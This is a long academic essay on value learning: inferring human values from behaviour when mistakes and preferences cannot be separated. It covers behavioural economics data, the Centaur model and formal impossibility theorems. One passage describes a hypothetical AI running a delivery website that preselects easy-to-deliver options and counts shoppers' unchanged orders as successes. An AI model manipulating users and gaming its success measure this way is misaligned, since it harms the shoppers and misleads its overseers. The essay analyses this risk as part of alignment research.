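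### Other countries

The direction of these biases seems to vary less between countries than their size does. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* notes that a recent multi-sample replication by Ruggeri and colleagues fully reproduced Kahneman and Tversky's results for choices between sure and probable prizes. It also cites a study that found substantial differences in the estimated parameters of prospect theory across 53 nations.

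Circumstances may matter as well as nationality. In the 53-nation study, 94% of Italian participants showed the reflection effect, a tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. The effect largely disappeared in newer Italian samples collected during disasters and other periods of upheaval. Those participants tended to prefer certain outcomes, and comparing them with people of the same age in Ruggeri's data made little difference to this result. The samples differed in other ways, so the upheaval is only a possible cause. If it is the cause, an AI using a model fitted in calm times could draw wrong conclusions about the same population in a crisis.

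Patience varies a great deal between countries. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey of students in 45 countries in which how much people discounted future rewards correlated with cultural measures, such as how they think about the future, but had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates. These national differences are reproducible. *Universal time preference* combines many studies into one score per country, and these scores correlate at 0.89 with an independent survey measure of patience across 76 countries. An AI could sensibly start from a national average, but it would still have to learn how a particular person differs from it.

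### One person, several measures

An individual's attitude to risk is hard to measure. Psychologists can ask people how willing they are to take risks, ask how often they do risky things, or watch them choose between gambles and play games for money. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of all three kinds. People's answers to both kinds of question were nearly as stable over time as their scores for major personality traits. Their behaviour in the gambles and games was considerably less stable, even less so than self-reports of mood and emotion.

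A large study by Frey and colleagues in 2017 used 39 measures of risk taking on the same people. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that one general factor accounted for 61% of the variance the study's statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, including health, traffic, work and choices between lotteries, accounted for the rest. The general factor was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart. Many of the behavioural measures had poor reliability and agreed poorly with one another. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as a reasonable standard for the correlation between repeated measurements and 0.5 as the minimum for two measures of the same thing.

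This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from behaviour. Behavioural tasks are the closest thing in psychology to the data such a system would use, and they are the least consistent measures. Lottery choices, which supply most of the evidence for prospect theory, even have a statistical factor of their own, so a person's loss aversion (λ) in lotteries may not predict well how they drive or whether they see a doctor.

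How serious the inconsistency is depends on its cause. Some of the instability must be noise, because a laboratory task may last a few minutes and yield only a handful of choices. An AI with years of records would do better. But people may also have no single attitude to risk for the tasks to measure, in which case more records of the same kind won't help. The stability of self-reports doesn't show that they are accurate either, since people can hold the same mistaken view of their own willingness to take risks for years.

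### Taking a fitted model to new gambles

A theory's form might be right even if its parameters vary, and a theory of the right form should lose less accuracy on new data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Each participant had stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a given lottery. Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one group, then used it without refitting to predict another group's answers.

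Andrews and colleagues found that machine learning predicted slightly better than economic models within a single group. Both of the algorithms they tried beat expected utility theory and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, although prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. Prospect theory did better when the models had to predict a group they had not been fitted to. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error any of their models achieved when fitted to the new group. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

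A toy example illustrates the reason. A decision tree and expected utility theory are both fitted to one fact, that someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and then used to predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The tree's only possible output is $3, which is less than the lottery's worst prize. Under expected utility theory, the $3 valuation implies a degree of risk aversion, which gives a prediction of about $10.80. The correct value in the example is $11.

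New lotteries hurt the algorithms' predictions more than new people did. One of the 14 papers gave people in 30 countries almost the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only those data, the economic models and the algorithms transferred about equally well. The random forest did worst when the people in its training group had seen only one pair of prizes, with varying odds. The gap between the economic models and the algorithms also shrank when they were trained on three groups instead of one.

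This is some of the best evidence that behavioural theories describe something real about how people evaluate options. Flexible models can fit familiar choices without capturing how people evaluate them, but then they have no basis for predicting choices when the options change. An AI that acts for people will constantly meet options that nobody in its data has faced, so a theory that extrapolates well is very useful, even if it is slightly less accurate on familiar options. Still, the new two-prize lotteries were similar to the old ones, and prospect theory's error was sometimes more than two and a half times the lowest achievable error.

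### Laboratory students and online workers

A model trained on one set of people's choices can predict another set less accurately, even when both involve the same kind of gamble. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues compared CPC15, a dataset of choices made by 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities, with Choices13k, which came from workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained neural networks on each dataset and tested them on both. A network trained on the laboratory data was typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 points on the online ones. A network trained on the online data was off by about 11 points on new online problems and 14 on the laboratory ones, although it had learned from far more gambles.

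Thomas and colleagues then found that the networks disagreed most when one option was clearly better, especially when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, which means that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every possible sum. For example, gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more, although B's $90 looks attractive next to A's $14. In nearly all such problems, 84% to 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62% to 97% online.

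Choosing a dominated gamble is one of the clearest mistakes in risky choice, because anyone who prefers more money to less should avoid it, whatever their attitude to risk. So the two groups probably differed in how many mistakes they made, not only in what they wanted. Thomas and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They took the laboratory network and assumed that 27.6% of the online workers guessed at random, while the rest chose as the students did but with more noise. On the online data, this closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network's prediction error and the online network's.

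The online workers' extra noise multiplies the log-odds of every choice by 0.62, which is the same as cutting β by 38% in the Boltzmann formula. Suppose 95% of the students choose gamble A. A machine that assumes β = 1 would infer that A is better by 2.9. Under the noise model, only about 76% of the online workers choose A, so the machine would infer an advantage of 1.2, although we have assumed that both groups feel the same about the gambles. The machine still ranks A first but gets the strength of the preference badly wrong, which matters when it has to trade one thing off against another. Christiano and colleagues make the same kind of correction when they assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The right percentage evidently depends on who is answering and how carefully.

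### Centaur

Each of these models covers one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds with a single model, Centaur. They first assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments range from gambling and memory tasks to problems that require planning. They rewrote each participant's whole session as plain text, with the instructions, options, choices and any feedback in order.

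They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on these transcripts. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. The training rewarded only correct predictions of what the participant did, so the model did not learn to reproduce the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues measured success by the average negative log-likelihood, a score that falls as a model gives higher probability to the responses people made. A model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

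| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new people, Centaur gave the actual response a typical probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It did better than them in all but one experiment. In the test with a new cover story, a game about spaceships looking for treasure became one about magic carpets. In the test with a third option, the specialised model was taken from the two-option version and did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

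That last result seems to contradict Andrews and colleagues, since here the flexible model transferred and the theory did not. Differences in training probably explain this. The algorithms Andrews and colleagues used had no prior training and learned from one group of people, while Centaur was built on Llama, which had already been trained on text, and then learned from 160 experiments. Andrews and colleagues also found that flexible models catch up as the training data become more varied.

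Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some tasks by itself, with its own earlier choices fed back in as input. This is a harder test than predicting a person's next choice, because errors can build up. In one gambling game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another task, some simulated players planned ahead, some relied on habit and some mixed the two, as people do. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards people in rich Western countries and contains no information about participants' age, personality or background.

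### The criticisms of Centaur

The most damaging criticism is that Centaur may rely too little on the task. Its input includes all of a participant's earlier choices, which help predict the next one because people often repeat themselves or alternate. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still outperformed specialised models when given only the history of choices, but did worse than they did in some tasks when that history was removed. Binz and colleagues' own checks also suggest this. When they had Centaur predict each choice in the Choices13k data separately, it only matched the specialised model.

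According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the description of Centaur's task with the words "Please choose option A". A person would pick A, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct for the original question. Liu and Ding attribute this to overfitting, meaning that Centaur relied on statistical cues in the training data that have little to do with what a question means.

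The shopper in the delivery example orders A 80% of the time when A is preselected, and a model that predicts people will repeat their past choices will get this right. If the shopper prefers B by 0.61 and preselection adds 2 to an option's value, then preselecting B instead cuts the share of orders for A to about 7%, but that model still predicts 80%. A model that represents the effect of preselection would get both cases right. Tests that change the situation can therefore reveal a missing bias that ordinary prediction tests don't. Centaur's results on such tests are mixed. It still predicted choices well when a task's story was changed to one about magic carpets and when a third option was added, but it failed to follow a plain instruction.

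*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but argues that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, ones it would probably fail if it did not work as people do. It adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition, such as those on memory and reaction speed, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives absurd instructions. This is a serious defect in a model of bounded rationality, because those limits are supposed to cause people's mistakes.

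Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy and artificial players with only 35%, which shows what the model learned from human data but is little evidence of what the method could learn from other data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference from matching behaviour to matching mechanisms, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that models of this type are general at all.

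Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this. They describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step and give an example, using an experiment in which people picked between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. As a formal model, this predicted people's choices much less accurately than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people sometimes sided with the best expert against the majority. A weighted blend of the two rules, which anyone can read, predicted as well as Centaur.

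This is a good answer to the complaint that Centaur offers no explanations, and it suggests that such models can be used to find what a simpler theory has missed. Reward inference needs the simpler theory, because Centaur turns a text into probabilities of responses and has no reward function for a machine to infer. The blended rule at least describes a way of choosing, but the data do not show whether people count ratings because they think every expert deserves an equal say or because it is quicker than weighing each expert's record.

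## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Even if a machine could predict exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, it would still have to work out what the person values. Paul Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem". The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of the person's responses to anything they might observe, and it has to describe, at least roughly, what the person wants. Christiano calls the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still wide open. There is now a proof that the machine cannot solve it from the table alone.

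### Christiano's argument

In a simplified version of the delivery example, the shopper always orders option A when the form preselects A, and option B when it preselects B or nothing. Most people would say the shopper prefers B and fails to notice when the form has already ticked A.

Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person, which here means leaving A ticked whenever the website has ticked it. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which entries in the table are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

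The usual methods of machine learning cannot produce such a model of human mistakes. Engineers rank models by how well they predict, and every model that reproduces the whole table predicts equally well, whichever entries it treats as mistakes. Somebody would have to write the model of mistakes by hand, and Christiano doubts that this is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers are looking for.

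The point about prediction is much more certain than the doubt about writing the model by hand. That doubt is a judgement about how hard the task is, and progress in cognitive science could prove it wrong.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He does not expect the same approach to work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

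### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, expressed the point about prediction mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a score between -1 and 1. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations, takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the machine's task is to find the right compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has the person's complete policy, so further observation cannot help.

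Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the machine assumes something about the planner.

Three compatible pairs are especially important because anyone can construct them from the policy alone. In the first, the planner ignores reward and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the person is fully rational and gets a reward for doing exactly what they do. The third reverses both signs of the second, so the person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do and always chooses the action with the lowest reward. The table below shows all three for the shopper, along with the commonsense reading and its mirror image. The last column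 gives the orders that a machine would place on the three forms (A preselected, B preselected, nothing preselected) if it tried to maximise the reward in that row.

| Explanation | What the shopper wants | How the shopper chooses | Machine's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | B scores 1, A scores 0 | Keeps any preselected option, otherwise takes the better one | B, B, B |
| Planner ignores reward | Everything scores 0 | Follows the fixed list A, B, B | Anything |
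| Every act is optimal | On each form, the option the shopper orders scores 1 and the other 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | A, B, B |
| Every act is the worst possible | On each form, the option the shopper orders scores -1 and the other 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | B, A, A |
| Common sense reversed | B scores -1, A scores 0 | Keeps any preselected option, otherwise takes the worse one | A, A, A |

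All five explanations predict the shopper's behaviour perfectly. A machine built to assume that every act is optimal copies the shopper, which is the imitation Christiano warned about. If it is instead built to treat every act as the worst possible, it undoes every choice the shopper makes.

The three artificial pairs are absurd as psychology, but less absurd pairs raise the same problem. A comment on the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. One machine could infer that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not need it to wake up. Another could infer that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because the person would be happy on it and would keep taking it. Each machine can fit all of the person's behaviour by adjusting its account of where the person goes wrong.

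### How badly a machine could do

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the reward a machine loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Writing V for the total reward a policy is expected to earn, the regret of policy π under reward function R is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}$$

where the star marks the best possible policy for R. They use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. Whatever policy π the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be:

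$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

A single order shows where the half comes from. Scores run from -1 to 1, so the machine's regret is at most 2, when it orders something worth -1 and the alternative is worth 1. Suppose it orders A with probability q and B otherwise. If A is worth 1 and B is worth -1, its expected regret is 2(1 - q), and if the values are reversed, it is 2q. At least one of these is always 1 or more, which is half the maximum, and both equal 1 only when the machine chooses by a fair coin toss. A machine that knows the shopper's entire table but assumes nothing about the planner can therefore guarantee no better result than a coin toss would.

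This is a worst-case bound, so it does not show that a real system would do nearly this badly. It is also the less original half of the work. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS, who read a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought this half added little to what Everitt and colleagues had shown and advised emphasising simplicity instead.

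Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a machine able to influence people can exploit the ambiguity. For example, a machine that runs the delivery website might assign some probability to the view that shoppers are always rational. On that view, a shopper who keeps a preselected A wants A, so the machine could preselect whatever is easiest to deliver and count each order as a success. If it used the commonsense view instead, it would count the same orders as mistakes it had caused.

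### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as relativity predicts. No observation could favour one over the other. This does no harm in physics, because an engineer could build the same satellite using either theory. Two explanations of the shopper's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but machines that act on them will place different orders.

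In terms of probability, any two compatible pairs give the observed behaviour a probability of 1, so observing it leaves their relative odds where they started:

$$\frac{P(p_1, R_1 \mid \pi)}{P(p_2, R_2 \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(p_1, R_1)}{P(p_2, R_2)}$$

Which pair the machine chooses depends entirely on how plausible it rated each one beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not favour the correct pair, so preferring simpler pairs is not enough to identify it.

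The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any compatible pair, one short instruction, applying the planner to the reward function, produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer can build each of the three artificial pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so none of them is much more complex than the policy, and all three are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing a pair only adds two minus signs, so whatever the correct pair is, its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite, is about as simple.

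"About" and "not much" refer to a fixed number of extra characters, which depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the correct pair is "0". Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The same NIPS reviewer objected that the fixed number might be large, in which case being among the simplest pairs would mean little, but still expected the central claim to hold.

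Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to solve the problem. A penalty on slow programs would count against the reward function under which every act is optimal, because that function has to work out what the person would do each time it scores an action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's code can take a shortcut and avoid most of the delay. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow a pair that ignores reward in half of all situations and treats every act as optimal in the other half.

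They also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the artificial ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. The correct pair has to specify the size of every mistake, a detail the artificial pairs don't need. In a well-known anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account would have to give the size of that effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) likewise says that knowing the planner and the reward function gives you strictly more information than knowing the policy.

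Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the extra information needed to separate values from mistakes comes from judgements that people disagree about. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers break the rules of expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

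This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but the main conclusion does not depend on it. Even if the correct pair were as simple as any other, it would only tie for simplest with the artificial pairs and its own mirror image.

### Using more tasks

If people choose optimally, observing them in enough different environments lets IRL narrow down their reward function until only harmless ambiguities remain, such as whether every reward is doubled. Adding environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation.

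A better version of the reply looks for structure across tasks. People's biases stay much the same when their goals change between tasks, so a good model of mistakes should work in many tasks and leave a simple goal in each. This counts heavily against a planner that follows a fixed list, or a reward function tailored to each form, because somebody would have to rewrite them for every new task.

Consistent behaviour across different kinds of choice does not count against the mirror-image explanation, in which people reliably choose the opposite of what they value. A shopper who always takes the worse option on a blank form could do the same with phone contracts and pensions. Excluding this possibility requires assuming that people are closer to rational than to perfectly anti-rational, at least when the task is simple. Researchers who try to learn biases from data make similar assumptions,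 such as that people are nearly Boltzmann-rational.

More tasks can expose contrived explanations, but they cannot separate a bias from a taste when both carry over from task to task. Suppose the shopper is fully rational, B is worth 1 more than A, and leaving a form unchanged is worth 2. With A preselected, keeping A gives 2 and switching to B gives 1, so the shopper keeps A. On the other two forms the shopper orders B. This explanation fits the table exactly, is as easy to describe as inattention, and predicts the same behaviour on every other form with a preselected option. Goldin and Reck had the same problem with pension defaults, where they could not tell from people's choices how much of the apparent cost of opting out was real.

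### Asking people about their mistakes

The machine shouldn't ignore a shopper who says, "I meant to order B." But the correction helps only if the machine assumes that people are more reliable when they talk about what they want than when they fill in forms. In the formal problem, speech is behaviour too, and the table already contains the shopper's answer to every question.

In the discussion below Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested that an AI could first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and learn the rest later from the lives they prefer. Shah replied that this proposal contains its own model of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and could work, but it could also be wrong. For example, people may say they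 want an AI to leave their opinions alone when they would be better off hearing its arguments. The reader agreed that this was possible, and said he wanted freedom from an AI's influence only because he knew no safe way to give it up.

There is evidence that people's testimony about their own values is unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people failed to see biases in themselves that they saw in other people. A machine that relied on testimony would therefore need to decide which of a person's statements to believe. Still, most people already assume that each other's considered statements deserve extra weight, so this is a more natural starting assumption than most.

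### Looking inside the brain

The theorems concern behaviour, and two people who behave identically may be reasoning differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. A woman playing against Bob holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. That hand is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls.

Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could tell which explanation was right by reading the code. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from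 Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

This is the best of the replies that rely on evidence, because it adds information that behaviour does not contain. But reading the program works only if a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability. Neurons have no labels, so researchers would have to decide what each pattern of activity represents before they could say what the person was trying to do.

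Even a correctly labelled brain might not show whether the shopper's choice reflects their values or a mistake. A scan might show that the shopper never compares the two options when one is already ticked, but skipping the comparison could be either a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

### Assuming that people make the best use of limited minds

Resource rationality offers a general answer to that question. It is the hypothesis that people make the best use of their limited mental resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a given situation as the one that achieves the best balance between results and effort. Slightly simplified, their definition is

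$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \Big( \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the time and mental effort}] \Big)$$

where H is the set of heuristics that a human brain can carry out. People do not have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it for them.

A researcher using the method first specifies the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then proposes which mental operations are available and how much time or effort each one takes, works out the best heuristic under those limits, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the limits and tries again.

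The hypothesis is attractive for value learning because it fixes the planner. If people do the best they can within known limits, only the reward function is left to infer. This rules out the mirror images, since nobody who does their best on a blank form picks the worse option. It also explains the shopper's behaviour. If the effort of checking the form counts as a loss of 2 and B is better by only 1, checking is not worth it. A machine that can check without any effort from the shopper should then order B.

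Lieder and Griffiths list many behaviours that this approach can explain. Satisficing is the best strategy for some problems in which information is hard to obtain. People may give too much weight to extreme outcomes because they reserve their attention for the most important events. Other work they cite derives hyperbolic discounting and the probability distortions of prospect theory from limits on attention. However, the approach does not fit experiments in which people judge which way a set of dots is moving, because they gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their earnings.

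The main objection is that a researcher who can choose the limits freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If B were better by 5, the shopper ought to start checking the form. If the shopper still did not, the researcher could make the behaviour optimal again by raising the assumed cost of checking from 2 to 6. In a commentary published with the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Davis and Marcus add that the claim becomes meaningless at the extreme, because the brain's own makeup limits everything it does. They also doubt that parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, or people who die taking selfies, are making good use of limited resources.

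This complaint predates resource rationality. *The Bayesian boom* summarises a 2012 critique by Bowers and Davis, who argued that models of the mind as an ideal statistician had enough adjustable parts to explain almost any behaviour as optimal. A contribution to *Mind, rationality, and cognition* likewise argues that those who explain away apparent errors have too many ways to do so and need principled limits on using them.

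Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental limits are real and measurable. They say researchers should measure these limits independently where they can, and otherwise judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They also reply to Davis and Marcus that a heuristic can be the best on average in the environments people are adapted to and still fail badly in particular cases. Both replies are reasonable, but Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits by fitting them to behaviour, and that careless assumptions could lead researchers to explain "genuinely irrational behaviors" by limits that don't exist.

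We also cannot assume that evolution has already found the best heuristics. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the search evolution would have to carry out is computationally intractable. Evolution could still find heuristics that are good but not the best, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect. But a machine that learns values needs to know which departures from the ideal remain, because those are the mistakes.

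The most serious difficulty is that the method starts from a known goal. In a laboratory the experimenter usually knows what participants are trying to do, because the experimenter pays them to do it. A value-learning machine has to infer the goal, and if it must also estimate the limits from the same behaviour, different combinations of goal and limits can fit equally well. A gain of 1 with an effort cost of 2 and a gain of 5 with an effort cost of 6 produce the same table for the shopper. In both cases the machine would correctly learn that B is better, but not whether B is worth an extra charge of 3. Armstrong and Mindermann add that deriving the goal from evolution would not solve this, because people's goals are certainly not evolution's.

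In their response to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths say that they treat optimality as a working assumption that generates hypotheses about how the mind works, and are not claiming that the human mind is resource-rational. That is a good defence of the method in psychology, where a failed prediction leads to a better model, but a weaker basis for a machine that would use the same assumption to define mistakes. Matteo Colombo, another commentator, asks why resource rationality should count as a standard for how people ought to think. Lieder and Griffiths answer that its authority comes from expected utility theory, so the question becomes whether people should follow that theory.

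### Normative assumptions

All these replies depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Comparing tasks requires assuming that people are not anti-rational. Relying on testimony requires assuming that some statements are more trustworthy than actions. Resource rationality becomes a normative assumption when a machine uses it to decide what is a mistake. Brain data are ordinary evidence, but a machine would still need a normative assumption to judge whether a mechanism in the brain expresses a value or produces a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

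Needing such an assumption is not a flaw in itself. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, although the theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and designers could give a machine the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

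Data cannot correct a wrong normative assumption, and some assumptions are much safer than others. Hardly anyone would dispute that people choosing between two familiar options on a blank form usually take the one they prefer, and that assumption is enough to rule out the mirror images. Whether keeping a preselected option is an oversight or a preference is far more open to dispute, and the assumption chosen determines what the shopper's machine orders.

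Even the right planner may not be enough. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* assumes that anyone who knows a person's irrationality and behaviour can deduce the person's preferences. But if the shopper always keeps what is preselected, only the blank form gives evidence of which option the shopper prefers. All of this also assumes that people have settled preferences beneath their mistakes, which some economists deny.

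### Narrow and ambitious uses

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes of what a machine could learn about what someone wants. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might pursue goals quite different from those the person would have chosen. A narrow system learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

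*Ambitious vs narrow value learning* concludes by arguing that researchers have been too quick to dismiss narrow value learning. People working with AI assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so helping them with their short-term goals could be enough. People would still decide what larger aims those goals should serve.

This reduces the stakes, because a person can notice a badly scheduled appointment and fix it, but the theorems hold for small tasks as well as large ones. The behaviour of a driver who stops at every red light is also consistent with wanting to crash and being very bad at it. Engineers can ignore this possibility because everyone agrees on what drivers want. Choosing a delivery option is at least as narrow a task as driving, but people who agree about every entry in the shopper's table can still disagree about whether the machine should untick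 the box.

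## Proofs about how errors in the human model affect the inferred values

Even if the designers of a value-learning machine agree on what counts as a mistake, the human model they write will be wrong in places, because nobody knows exactly how strongly a particular shopper responds to a preselected option, or how steeply Alice discounts the future. Designers can improve the model and expect the machine to get closer to what people want if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. But if small errors can cause large ones, a nearly correct model may be little safer than a crude one.

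Hong and colleagues have proved theorems about how errors in the human model affect the inferred values, and so have Skalse and Abate. Only Hong and colleagues are hopeful, but the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about which reward functions a person might have and when two reward functions count as close.

### How Hong and colleagues measure the errors

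Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, which might include the value of reaching a goal. For every possible θ, the human model gives the probability of each action in each situation. The machine infers the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

They considered measuring how badly a machine would perform if it acted on the inferred reward, but decided against it. People usually infer a reward function to use it in a new environment, and even a small difference between two reward functions can greatly affect performance in some environment. Performance therefore can't be bounded without knowing something about where the machine will act.

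To measure the error in the human model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single decision it is

$$D = \sum_{a} P_{\text{person}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{person}}(a)}{P_{\text{model}}(a)}$$

This divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's, and it grows when the model gives a low probability to something the person often does. The worst-case version takes the largest divergence over all situations and values of θ. The weighted version averages the divergence over the situations the person actually gets into, with θ at its true value.

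The shopper example shows what the weighted version measures. The shopper prefers B by 0.61 but orders A 80% of the time because preselection adds 2 to A's pull. Given the shopper's true reward, a Boltzmann model that ignores preselection predicts that only 35% of orders will be for A, a divergence of 0.42. But the same model predicts the orders perfectly when given a reward that favors A by 1.39, which is the reward the machine infers. So a model can have a large error in this sense and still predict behavior perfectly. Calculating the error requires knowing the person's true reward, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

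### A tiny error that ruins the inference

In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred values. The theorem covers environments with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such environment, any human model, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and under every θ, and who is more likely to take the observed actions than any others. When the machine infers this person's θ, the squared reward error is more than half of the largest value it could have.

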